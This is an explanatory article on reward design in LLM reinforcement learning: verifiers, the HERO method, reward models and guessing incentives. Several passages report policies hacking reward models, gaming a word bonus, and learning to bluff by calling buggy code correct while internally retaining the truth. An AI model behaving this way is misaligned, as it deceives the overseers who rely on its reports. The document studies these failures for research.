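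A single training run supported this. With xVerify-3B-Ia as the second reader, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's through step 550, well past where the run with R1-Distill-Verifier had failed. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination reached 21.7%, compared with 15.3% to 20.4% for the other DeepScaleR runs at their best checkpoints. Huang and colleagues report only that benchmark for the run.

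Fine-tuning a verifier that reasons doesn't always lead to collapse. General-verifier is also fine-tuned and writes out its reasoning, and it gave some of the best results in the training table. Training with the untuned DeepSeek model didn't collapse either, even though empty symbols fooled it 23.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a stronger policy or a longer run might expose it, and a 450-step test like StepFun's could end too early to show it.

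### Ranking responses within the same verdict

A second check still returns only pass or fail, so it can't help when the responses in a group really are all wrong or all right. Tao and colleagues propose a method called HERO to help in these cases. The verifier's result places each response in a high or low range of rewards, and a reward model sets the exact reward within that range.

The reward model first scores every response. Then, separately for accepted and rejected responses, HERO rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

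$$q = \frac{u - u_{\text{low}}}{u_{\text{high}} - u_{\text{low}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $u$ is the reward model's score for the response, and $u_{\text{low}}$ and $u_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest scores among responses in the group with the same verdict. The reward is

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha q & \text{if the verifier rejects the response} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta q & \text{if the verifier accepts it} \end{cases}$$

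Rejected responses therefore score between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and accepted ones between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. Tao and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.05 for easy-to-check problems and to 0.1 for the rest. At 0.1, the bands run from −0.1 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 1.1, so no rejected response can outscore an accepted one.

The table shows an invented group of four responses to the angle problem, with both constants set to 0.1. The reference answer is π/4, and the rules wrongly reject 45°. The last three columns give the GRPO advantage under the verifier alone, under HERO, and with a second reader that marks 45° as correct.

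| Response | Verdict of the rules | Reward-model score | HERO reward | Advantage: verifier alone | Advantage: HERO | Advantage: second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π/4, clear working | Accepted | 5 | 1.1 | +1.00 | +1.18 | +0.58 |
| π/4, muddled working | Accepted | 2 | 0.9 | +1.00 | +0.78 | +0.58 |
| 45°, correct | Rejected | 6 | 0.1 | −1.00 | −0.78 | +0.58 |
| π/3, wrong | Rejected | 1 | −0.1 | −1.00 | −1.18 | −1.73 |

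The reward model gives the 45° response its highest score, so HERO moves it to the top of the rejected band. Its reward is still 0.8 below that of the lowest accepted response, and its advantage remains negative, so training still discourages this correct answer, though less strongly than before. With a second reader, training would have reinforced it. In a mixed group, HERO reduces the penalty for a false negative but doesn't remove it.

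The same limit protects the policy from false positives. If the score of 6 had gone to the wrong answer, π/3, a simple sum of score and verdict would have given it 6, as much as the clearly worked correct answer and twice as much as the muddled one. Under HERO it could get no more than 0.1. Adding the two signals seems to be a poor way to combine them. Tao and colleagues tried three weighted sums, which reached 55.9% to 58.7% on easy-to-check tests, compared with 58.3% for the verifier alone and 62.0% for HERO. *Tulu 3* had also found that adding a reward model's scores to the verdicts made grade-school math results worse.

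HERO also weights each prompt by how much the reward model's scores vary across the responses to it. It multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a larger number if the scores vary more than usual, and by a smaller number if they vary less. In the settings listed for the experiments, this number ranges from 0.4 to 3. The weighting is meant to focus training on prompts where responses differ.

### HERO's results in three kinds of training

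Tao and colleagues briefly fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, on the models' own correct answers before the main training. The reward model was AceMath-7B-RM. Each training run used 2,000 easy-to-check problems, 2,000 hard-to-check ones, or 1,000 of each. Each cell of the table gives average accuracy on four easy-to-check benchmarks, then average accuracy on two hard-to-check ones, for which a GPT model graded responses against reference answers.

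| Model and training problems | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen, hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen, mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker, easy to check | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
| OctoThinker, hard to check | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
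| OctoThinker, mixed | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen scored 48.2 and 47.1 on the two sets of tests, and OctoThinker scored 33.3 and 27.0. HERO had the best average in all twelve comparisons. Its largest lead, 9.2 points over the verifier alone, came when Qwen was trained on easy-to-check problems. This is surprising for a method designed to help with answers that verifiers handle badly. OctoThinker, by contrast, gained most from hard-to-check problems.

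The second row shows the verifier's most striking failure. When Qwen trained on hard-to-check problems with the verifier alone, it scored 47.4 on the easy-to-check tests, 7.7 points below its score with the reward model alone and slightly below its score before reinforcement learning. So a reward model can be the better choice even in math, if the verifier can't parse the answers. But there are three reasons to be careful with this result.

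The verifier alone scored slightly higher than the reward model on the hard-to-check tests, 54.2 to 53.7. For OctoThinker, the reward model led by only 0.8 points on the easy-to-check tests.

The training problems may have been hard to solve as well as hard to check. Tao and colleagues generated solutions to 40,000 problems and drew the hard-to-check set from those whose answers failed the check. An answer can fail because the checker misreads it or because it is wrong. If many were wrong, the policy would often have failed every attempt at these problems in training, and it would have learned little from them even with a perfect verifier.

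Finally, the reward model's score of 55.1 is uncertain. The paper lists the same scores on all four easy-to-check benchmarks for the reward model's run on hard-to-check data and its run on mixed data. Two different training sets are very unlikely to produce identical scores, so one row may be a copying error.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that accuracy can collapse if training against the reward model runs too long. When the model trained on hard-to-check problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps and passed 40 by step 150. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then almost to zero. With mixed problems, accuracy climbed to about 80% before it crashed. With easy-to-check problems, it did not collapse. The reward-model runs in the results table scored about 80% on this benchmark, so those scores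 must come from earlier checkpoints or other runs.

The policy trained on a correctness reward model and clearly hacked it, which is the best argument for keeping the verifier's bands. The reward model's guidance was useful for a while, but on the hard-to-check problems it became severely harmful within 100 steps.

### Does GRPO undo the bands?

HERO's narrow bands are supposed to keep the reward model's influence small, but they may not do so under standard GRPO. Its formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels out their scale.

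If the verifier rejects four responses with reward-model scores of 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.3, HERO with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives them rewards of −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1. Their standard deviation is about 0.07, and dividing by it gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Using the reward model without a verifier gives the same advantages for these scores, as the earlier GRPO example showed. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.05 halves both the rewards and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

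When every response in a group gets the same verdict, HERO with standard GRPO trains only on the reward model's scores. The bands limit the reward model's influence only when the group contains both accepted and rejected responses. The verifier therefore doesn't protect the policy from the reward model's errors on the hardest problems, where the policy fails every time and a reward model is most likely to be wrong.

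Xu and colleagues report that early in training, their rules found no correct response for about 50% of prompts, and 35% of prompts really had none. So in about 70% of the groups where the rules rejected every response, the reward model would have no correct answer to promote and could only favor the most convincing wrong one. This might still help if that response is closer to a correct solution, and Tao and colleagues argue that it often is. A second reader would leave those groups alone and act only on the other 30%.

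The prompt weight has a similar problem. Multiplying every reward in a group by 3 also multiplies the average and the standard deviation by 3, so the weight cancels:

$$\frac{w\hat{r}_i - w\bar{r}}{w s} = \frac{\hat{r}_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $w$ is the weight, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average HERO reward, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The cancellation would be exact without the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

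Xu and colleagues give the standard formula for their own runs, but Tao and colleagues don't give theirs and may have used a version of GRPO that leaves out the division. Without the division, the weight would work as intended, and a group in which every answer was rejected would produce only a small update.

Their ablations (runs that remove or change one part of a method) don't settle the question. Adding the weight raised Qwen's accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on easy-to-check tests and from 69.4% to 73.2% on what appears to be HardVerify_Math alone. If the code divided by the standard deviation, the weight had almost no effect and these gains were mostly chance. Chance could explain the larger gain, because HardVerify_Math has 250 problems and the model answered each one once. The 3.8-point gain is about ten problems, and the standard error of a single score is nearly 3 points.

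The other ablations give a rough idea of which parts matter:

- **Rejected band:** Varying the rewards of rejected responses, while keeping a single reward for accepted ones, raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on easy-to-check tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on hard-to-check ones. Tao and colleagues conclude that ranking rejected responses matters more than ranking accepted ones.
- **Band width:** The narrowest setting, 0.05, worked best on easy-to-check problems. With mixed problems, 0.1 or 0.2 worked better, and results fell slightly beyond that.
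- **Size of the reward model:** Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one of 72 billion changed accuracy from 62.0% to 62.8% on easy-to-check tests and from 73.2% to 71.4% on hard-to-check ones. Both changes are small enough to be chance.

The effect of band width is consistent with either version of GRPO, because in mixed groups a wider band gives the reward model more influence even after division by the group's standard deviation.

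### What kind of reward model, and compared with what?

AceMath-7B-RM is a correctness reward model, so HERO's results don't show whether a preference reward model would help on problems with a verifier. But a model that rewards tone or layout is less useful for finding the most nearly correct of eight failed attempts.

Even AceMath-7B-RM agreed unevenly with the verifier when Tao and colleagues tested it on groups from one training step. They measured agreement by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. The median group had an AUROC of 0.92, but the average was only 0.79, and in 13.7% of groups the reward model did about as well as chance. HERO also needs the reward model to tell correct responses from wrong ones among those the verifier rejected, whereas this test measures how well it separates accepted responses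 from rejected ones, which the verifier already does. The paper's only evidence on similar cases is the earlier test on hard-to-check problems, where the reward model accepted many wrong responses along with the correct ones.

A model that reads the answers is a fairer baseline than the rules alone. Tao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with two model-based verifiers, general-verifier and a prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table lists the averages in the same order as before.

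| Training problems | Verifier alone (rules) | general-verifier | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 58.3 / 57.1 | 58.6 / 58.4 | 58.1 / 62.5 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 47.4 / 54.2 | 53.8 / 54.0 | 55.6 / 54.5 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.1 / 59.0 | 58.0 / 63.3 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

When trained on hard-to-check problems, HERO beat the rules by 9.4 points on the easy-to-check tests, but using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a pass/fail grader achieved 8.2 of those points just by reading the answers better. With mixed training, HERO led the Qwen grader by only 0.8 points on both sets of tests. HERO had a clear advantage only when trained on easy-to-check problems, where it led by nearly 4 points on each set. The rules already read most answers to those problems correctly, so the gain probably comes from ranking responses that share a verdict, which a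 pass/fail grader can't do.

Tao and colleagues didn't compare HERO with a rule-based check followed by a second reader, or combine the two. They would be simple to combine, because the second reader could correct the verdicts before the reward model ranks the responses in each band. For a developer choosing between them now, a second reader is the safer first step. Three groups report gains from model-based verifiers, TinyV adds only 6% overhead to training, and a verdict-only model such as xVerify has held up against attack. The evidence for HERO comes from single runs with two small models, and no outside team has confirmed it in the studies described here.

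## What happens to open-ended answers when a model is trained with verifiers alone?

Open-ended answers improve at first, then level off well below the quality reached by training with a reward model. In the most careful comparison so far, a small model trained on math problems with a verifier won 29.9% of comparisons on a test of everyday requests, up from 4.3% before training. When the same model was instead trained on chat requests with a preference reward model, it won 61.2%, and its math scores were about as good.

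The gap on everyday requests also appeared in a second model family and with a second judge. The similar math scores are weaker evidence, because some models get better at math when trained with almost any reward.

### What a rule can check in a condolence card

Suppose someone asks for help with a card to a colleague, Maria, whose father has died. The sender never met him. A program could check that the card contains Maria's name, stays under 80 words and has no unfilled blanks. All of these cards would pass:

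- "Dear Maria, I was so sorry to hear about your father. I'm thinking of you, and I'd be glad to cover your Thursday shifts this month."
- "Dear Maria, please accept my condolences on the death of your father. Regards."
- "Dear Maria, I will never forget your father's laugh. The world is darker without him."

Most people would prefer the card that offers help to the stiff, formulaic one, and the card about the laugh would embarrass a sender who had never heard it. But every card gets a reward of 1, so in a GRPO group they would all have an advantage of zero, and training would not teach the policy which one to write.

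More rules wouldn't help much. If a rule required the word "sorry", the policy could put "sorry" in every card without writing a better one. A reference card wouldn't help either. The reference answer π/4 works because all correct answers to that problem are equivalent. Two good cards may have almost nothing in common, so a model-based verifier that looked for a match would reject most good cards.

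The qualities of a good card also conflict, and readers weigh them differently. "He is in a better place" may comfort one person and offend another. Developers can train a reward model without settling this in advance, because people only have to choose between two cards, which they can do even if they can't state the rule behind their choice.

Many questions outside math do have reference answers. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu et al., 2025) used 638,000 college exam questions with expert-written answers from at least 48 subjects, including law, medicine and psychology. Only 45.4% of the multi-subject questions and 60.3% of the math questions it analysed had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. But two language models agreed closely on whether a response matched the expert's answer, with chance-corrected agreement above 0.86 in both sets, where 1 is perfect. Model-based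 verifiers can therefore extend RLVR to many exam questions that rules can't handle. They can't extend it to Maria's card, because a card can be good without matching an expert's.

### A test that separates prompts from rewards

RLVR and RLHF usually differ in both their prompts and their rewards, so a simple comparison can't tell which one matters. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model fresh from pre-training, with the same PPO settings and 5,000 prompts in every run. The prompts came from three pools:

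- Math: competition problems from the MATH training set.
- Web: questions with reference answers, mostly from science and engineering, with some from business, economics and history.
- Chat: open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% of them concerned mathematics or statistics.

A rule-based verifier graded the math responses, and the model-based general-verifier from the earlier comparisons graded the web responses. In other runs, Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter preference reward model, scored responses from any of the pools without a reference answer. Each run went through its prompts 15 times, which took about three hours on eight GPUs.

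The table gives the main results, with AIME averaged over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 contests. For AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, an LLM judge compared each response with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won. The AlpacaEval 2 score is adjusted for response length.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
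|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web, model-based verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Math, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Math training with a verifier helped somewhat on open-ended requests. Before training, a quarter of the model's Arena-Hard responses hit the length limit. Afterward, only 3.2% did. The model had probably learned to answer the request and stop, which any judge would prefer.

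More verifiable data didn't help. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained with the same model-based verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the two verifier runs in the table.

Switching to a reward model wasn't enough by itself either. On math prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by only 4.4 points. Replacing the math prompts with chat prompts then added another 26.9 points. Responses to competition problems differ little except in correctness, so the reward model had few other qualities to reinforce.

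No run could use a verifier on chat prompts, because those prompts have no reference answers. The best direct comparison of the two rewards is therefore on the web prompts, where the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval and 7.8 on Arena-Hard.

The AlpacaEval score of 61.2 may be too high, since that run's score jumped from 45.1 between the tenth and fifteenth passes through the prompts. But runs with two smaller reward models ended at 54.0 and 53.5, both more than 18 points above the better verifier run, so the gap doesn't depend on one unusually high checkpoint.

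On MATH500, the difference between 79.8 and 79.2 is three problems out of 500. Yin and colleagues conclude from the AIME scores that a verifier still helps on the hardest problems. That advantage is uncertain, because two runs that differed only in their random seed were 1.5 points apart on AIME. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the order reversed, with 15.7 for chat training and 13.5 for math training with the verifier. The gap on open-ended answers remained large in the bigger model, with AlpacaEval scores of 63.6 against 35.6.

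### Training on both kinds of prompt

Yin and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training. In some runs they split the 5,000 prompts equally between pools, and in others they trained on one pool and then another.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half math with verifier, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half web with verifier, half chat with reward model | 77.6 | 11.4 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
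| Half math, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Math with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web with verifier, then chat with reward model | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat with reward model, then math with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat with reward model, then web with verifier | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Every combination beat both verifier-only runs on the open-ended tests and kept most or all of the math gain. The two-stage runs had twice as much training, which may explain some of their lead on MATH500.

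When a verifier is used for half the prompts, the AlpacaEval score drops from 61.2 to 46.5. This seems to be because math problems took up half of a small training budget and so halved the chat training, rather than because the verifier undid what the reward model taught. The run graded about 31,000 responses to chat prompts. A separate run that graded the same number, but trained on 3,000 chat prompts and nothing else, scored 46.4.

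The order of the stages had less consistent effects. When math training with the verifier came last, it lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2 but not the Arena-Hard score.

### A second judge and a second model family

The judge in these tests, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, may share the reward model's biases. Both might favour long, heavily formatted answers, for example. The median AlpacaEval response had 729 tokens after chat training, compared with about 440 after training with a verifier. But the chat-trained model still led the math-trained one by 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard when the scoring discounted length and formatting.

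Yin and colleagues then had three of the models judged again by Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave much lower scores but ranked the models in the same order. The model trained on chat with the reward model scored 21.9 on AlpacaEval and 40.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.9 and 32.8 for the model trained on math with the verifier. These gaps were at most about half as large as under the first judge, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. No people rated these responses, and the two LLM judges may well share some preferences.

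The same recipe gave a clearer result on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned and so could answer chat requests.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 43.6 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Math, verifier | 46.8 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Web, model-based verifier | 42.6 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Math, reward model | 47.8 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
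| Chat, reward model | 47.2 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

Training with verifiers barely changed this model's open-ended scores. Its large effect on Qwen3-4B-Base therefore seems to have come from teaching a base model to answer at all.

### Reasoning before an open-ended answer

Models trained with verifiers usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested whether this reasoning also helps on open-ended requests. In their method, RLMT, the policy reasons before writing its response, and a preference reward model scores only the response. They used about 7,500 real user requests and trained a matching policy that answered directly for each one that reasoned.

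Reasoning raised the average score on three chat benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.0 for policies trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, human raters preferred a reasoning policy to its matching direct-answer policy 62% of the time, though a margin that size could be due to chance in such a small sample.

Bhaskar and colleagues also independently compared verifiers with reward models. They used GRPO to train a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 120 steps on chat requests, math problems or an equal mix of the two. The scores below are for the policies that reasoned. WildBench, another test of real user requests, is scored from −100 to 100.

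| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Math with verifier | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Chat with reward model | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Equal mix | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

Training on math with a verifier slightly lowered the chat scores. The mix kept nearly all of the math gain and most of the WildBench gain, but less than half of the AlpacaEval gain.

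The math results of this experiment conflict with those of Yin and colleagues. Chat training added only 0.6 points on MATH-500, while training with the verifier added 5.9. The gap was smaller for policies that answered directly, where chat training added 5.8 points and the verifier added 8.5.

The results also depend on the quality of the reward model. The reasoning policy averaged 14.8 on the three chat benchmarks with a weaker reward model, ArmoRM, compared with 35.4 with the standard one. Even the standard reward model can lead to reward hacking. When Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus for the word "absolutely", 96% of the reasoning policy's responses contained it by step 70, and 95% of the direct-answer policy's responses did by step 100.

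Reward models can also miss what a verifier would catch. IFEval tests whether a model obeys simple instructions such as "do not use commas". RLMT lowered the IFEval score of the model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 72.3 to 57.1. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which has trouble telling whether a response follows such an instruction. A program can easily check for commas, so a verifier is useful even for an open-ended request if part of it can be checked.

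### Would almost any reward have improved the math?

Yin and colleagues suggest that chat training improved math because a strong preference reward model may capture some aspects of correctness. But they didn't test random rewards, which have also improved a Qwen model's math.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment in *Spurious Rewards* and tried several other rewards on the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its MATH-500 accuracy started at 49.4%.

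| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched a wrong label | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues attributed much of the gain from useless rewards to the model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. During training, the share of responses with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more, even with useless rewards. Llama and OLMo models used code less effectively, which may explain why they gained so little from useless rewards.

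A reward decided by coin flip carries no information about which responses are good, so researchers have looked for another part of training that could favour good habits. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping. If clipping limits each change in a token's probability to 20% of its current value, the probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Random updates may then tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most.

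In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that this effect is too weak to explain the gains. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. Their explanation is that an accurate model writes few wrong responses, so a random reward seldom reinforces a mistake.

Direct evidence also supports the earlier suggestion that Qwen had already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.60% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that this kind of training leads Qwen models to retrieve stored answers. The gains on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, were much smaller, from −0.4 to 4.5 points for the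 rewards that didn't use correct answers.

Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, though. Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026) saw gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of pre-training and one from shortly after it began training on more carefully selected data, on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. The results varied widely among the 16 runs for each version, but they suggest that a model's earlier training strongly affects how much it gains from reinforcement learning.

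Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a simpler objection to claims like these. They argue that before crediting reinforcement learning with better reasoning, researchers should check that the trained model at least beats what the original model can do with a better prompt.

The math gains that Yin and colleagues measured seem to come partly from skills the model already had. After one pass through the prompts, MATH500 accuracy had risen from 71.6% to between 75.6% and 77.2% in all four runs they checked, whatever the prompts and reward, which was roughly half or more of the final gain. Better formatting explains little of the final gain, since the share of problems with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%.

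The Llama results give little support to the idea that a reward model can replace a verifier in math. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, chat training and math training with the verifier led to similar MATH500 scores, but each raised the score by only 3 to 4 points, a small gain for a test of 500 problems. On the larger Llama model that Bhaskar and colleagues used, math training with the verifier gave better results.

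The gap on open-ended answers is much harder to dismiss. Training with verifiers alone left conversational skill far behind on Qwen and almost unchanged on both Llama models. If any reward could draw out that skill, the verifiers would have done so too.

### Why pass/fail rewards encourage guessing

Pass/fail rewards can also make a model less willing to admit that it doesn't know something. Suppose a verifier pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and the policy has a probability $p$ of guessing correctly. The expected rewards are

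$$\text{guess: } p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p, \qquad \text{"I don't know": } 0$$

Guessing has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" whenever $p$, the chance that a guess is correct, is above zero. If $p$ is one in four and the policy writes three guesses and one "I don't know", the rewards might be 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO then gives the correct guess an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other responses −0.58. Training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as the wrong answers, while the three guesses average +0.19. If all three guesses are wrong, every advantage is zero, so training doesn't favor "I don't know" in that case either.

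Yin and colleagues used a model-based verifier on web prompts that gave 0 for a wrong answer and −0.5 for a response with no final answer. A plain "I don't know" outside the answer box would therefore score worse than a wrong guess.

Guessing is especially likely to be rewarded on multiple-choice questions. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) notes that the number of options sets the baseline chance that flawed reasoning is rewarded. If 40% of responses contain flawed reasoning and then pick one of four options at random, 10% of all responses are wrongly rewarded. With ten options, 4% are.

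A developer can change the arithmetic by charging for mistakes. If a wrong answer costs $w$ and "I don't know" earns 0, guessing pays only when

$$p - (1-p)w > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

A penalty of 1 for wrong answers makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%. Another option is to give a small reward, $b$, for "I don't know" and a larger one, $r$, for a correct answer. Answering is then worthwhile when $pr > b$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct.

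*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested whether GRPO follows this rule in practice. In one task, a model had to say whether a Python program was correct. It received a reward of $b$ for saying "correct", which wasn't checked, and $r$ for saying "buggy" with an input that made the program fail. The model could therefore bluff by calling a buggy program "correct" and always receive $b$.

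One of the code models found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts before training. If the reward is 1 for both verdicts, an honest attempt receives 0.735 on average and a bluff receives 1. The rule therefore predicts that the model will learn to bluff unless the reward for a working input is at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, including logic problems, two code models and grade-school math with an "I don't know" option. When honest attempts earned more reward on average, no run ended with a model that nearly always bluffed. When they earned less, most runs did, though a few just below the threshold recovered because the model got better at the task during training. In one logic task, a simple classifier could still recover the truth from the model's internal activity after the model had learned to bluff, so the model seems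 to have retained the information but stopped including it in its answers.

Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily caused the opposite error. When the average reward for an honest attempt was three times that for the bluff, the two code models labelled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

The "I don't know" setting has the same problem in reverse. There, the model solved 70.1% of the math problems it answered. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the rule predicts that the model will keep answering when "I don't know" earns 0.5, but will tend to give up on problems it could solve when "I don't know" earns 0.8. A developer therefore has to set the reward for "I don't know" according to the model's success rate, which changes during training. The exact threshold also depends on the algorithm, since these runs left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

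A reward model can score an honest "I don't know" above a confident mistake, so this arithmetic doesn't apply to it. Whether it scores them that way depends on which answer people preferred in its training data and whether they noticed the mistake.

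## How do recent training pipelines divide the work?

In four training pipelines from 2025 and 2026, DeepSeek and StepFun, two Chinese companies that release their models' weights, used verifiers for math and code and learned reward models for open-ended requests. The pipelines differ more in what kind of reward model they use and when they use it. DeepSeek-R1 used separate reward models that each output a single number, and used them only near the end of training. The three newer pipelines use language models that reason before they score, and in DeepSeek-V4 the policy itself scores the responses.

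### DeepSeek-R1: rules first, reward models at the end

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from rules alone, solved hard math problems but mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of their paper, Guo and colleagues describe the four stages they used to fix this:

1. They fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
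2. They ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with rules as the only source of reward.
3. They sampled responses from the resulting model, kept the best, added examples of writing and other general tasks, and fine-tuned on the mixture of about 800,000 examples.
4. They ran reinforcement learning again, this time on both reasoning problems and general requests.

The rules in the second stage included a reward for reasoning in one language. For example, a response earns 0.9 if 90 of the 100 words in its reasoning are in the right language. The reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but the team kept it because people find such reasoning easier to read. This human preference is simple enough for a program to check.

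Simple rules can't check most preferences, so the last stage needed reward models. The team had kept them out of reasoning training because of reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain them, but it had no rule for judging whether a letter was good. In the last stage, rules scored answers to math, code and logic problems, and one of two reward models scored the response to each general request. A response to someone asking for help with a condolence card would go to the helpfulness model, and a response to a dangerous request would go to the safety model.

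The team trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier general model, judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order because a judge may favour whichever it reads first. The team averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths across the dataset, so the reward model couldn't score well by relying on length.

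The helpfulness model is a preference reward model, but its preference labels came from DeepSeek-V3 instead of people. In effect, the team trained a network to reproduce an LLM judge's preferences as a single score. Human preferences could affect that score only through what DeepSeek-V3 had already learned about them.

The team trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. It learned to classify one response at a time instead of comparing two. It scored the whole response, including the reasoning, because harmful material can appear there too. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to minimize interference with the policy's reasoning.

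The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and the team used general requests and preference rewards only in the final 400. It had found that training longer on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. If this stage kept the earlier batch size of 32 prompts with 16 responses each, the 400 steps covered about 205,000 responses, some of them to reasoning problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps, 26 times as many as the 400 that used preference rewards.

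The short exposure probably did more to prevent hacking than the KL penalty, whose coefficient in the first round of reinforcement learning was 0.001, a hundredth of the value in the earlier worked example. The team kept most settings for the second round. Even a few hundred steps can be too many, since one policy that Tao and colleagues trained with a reward model alone collapsed within 100 steps.

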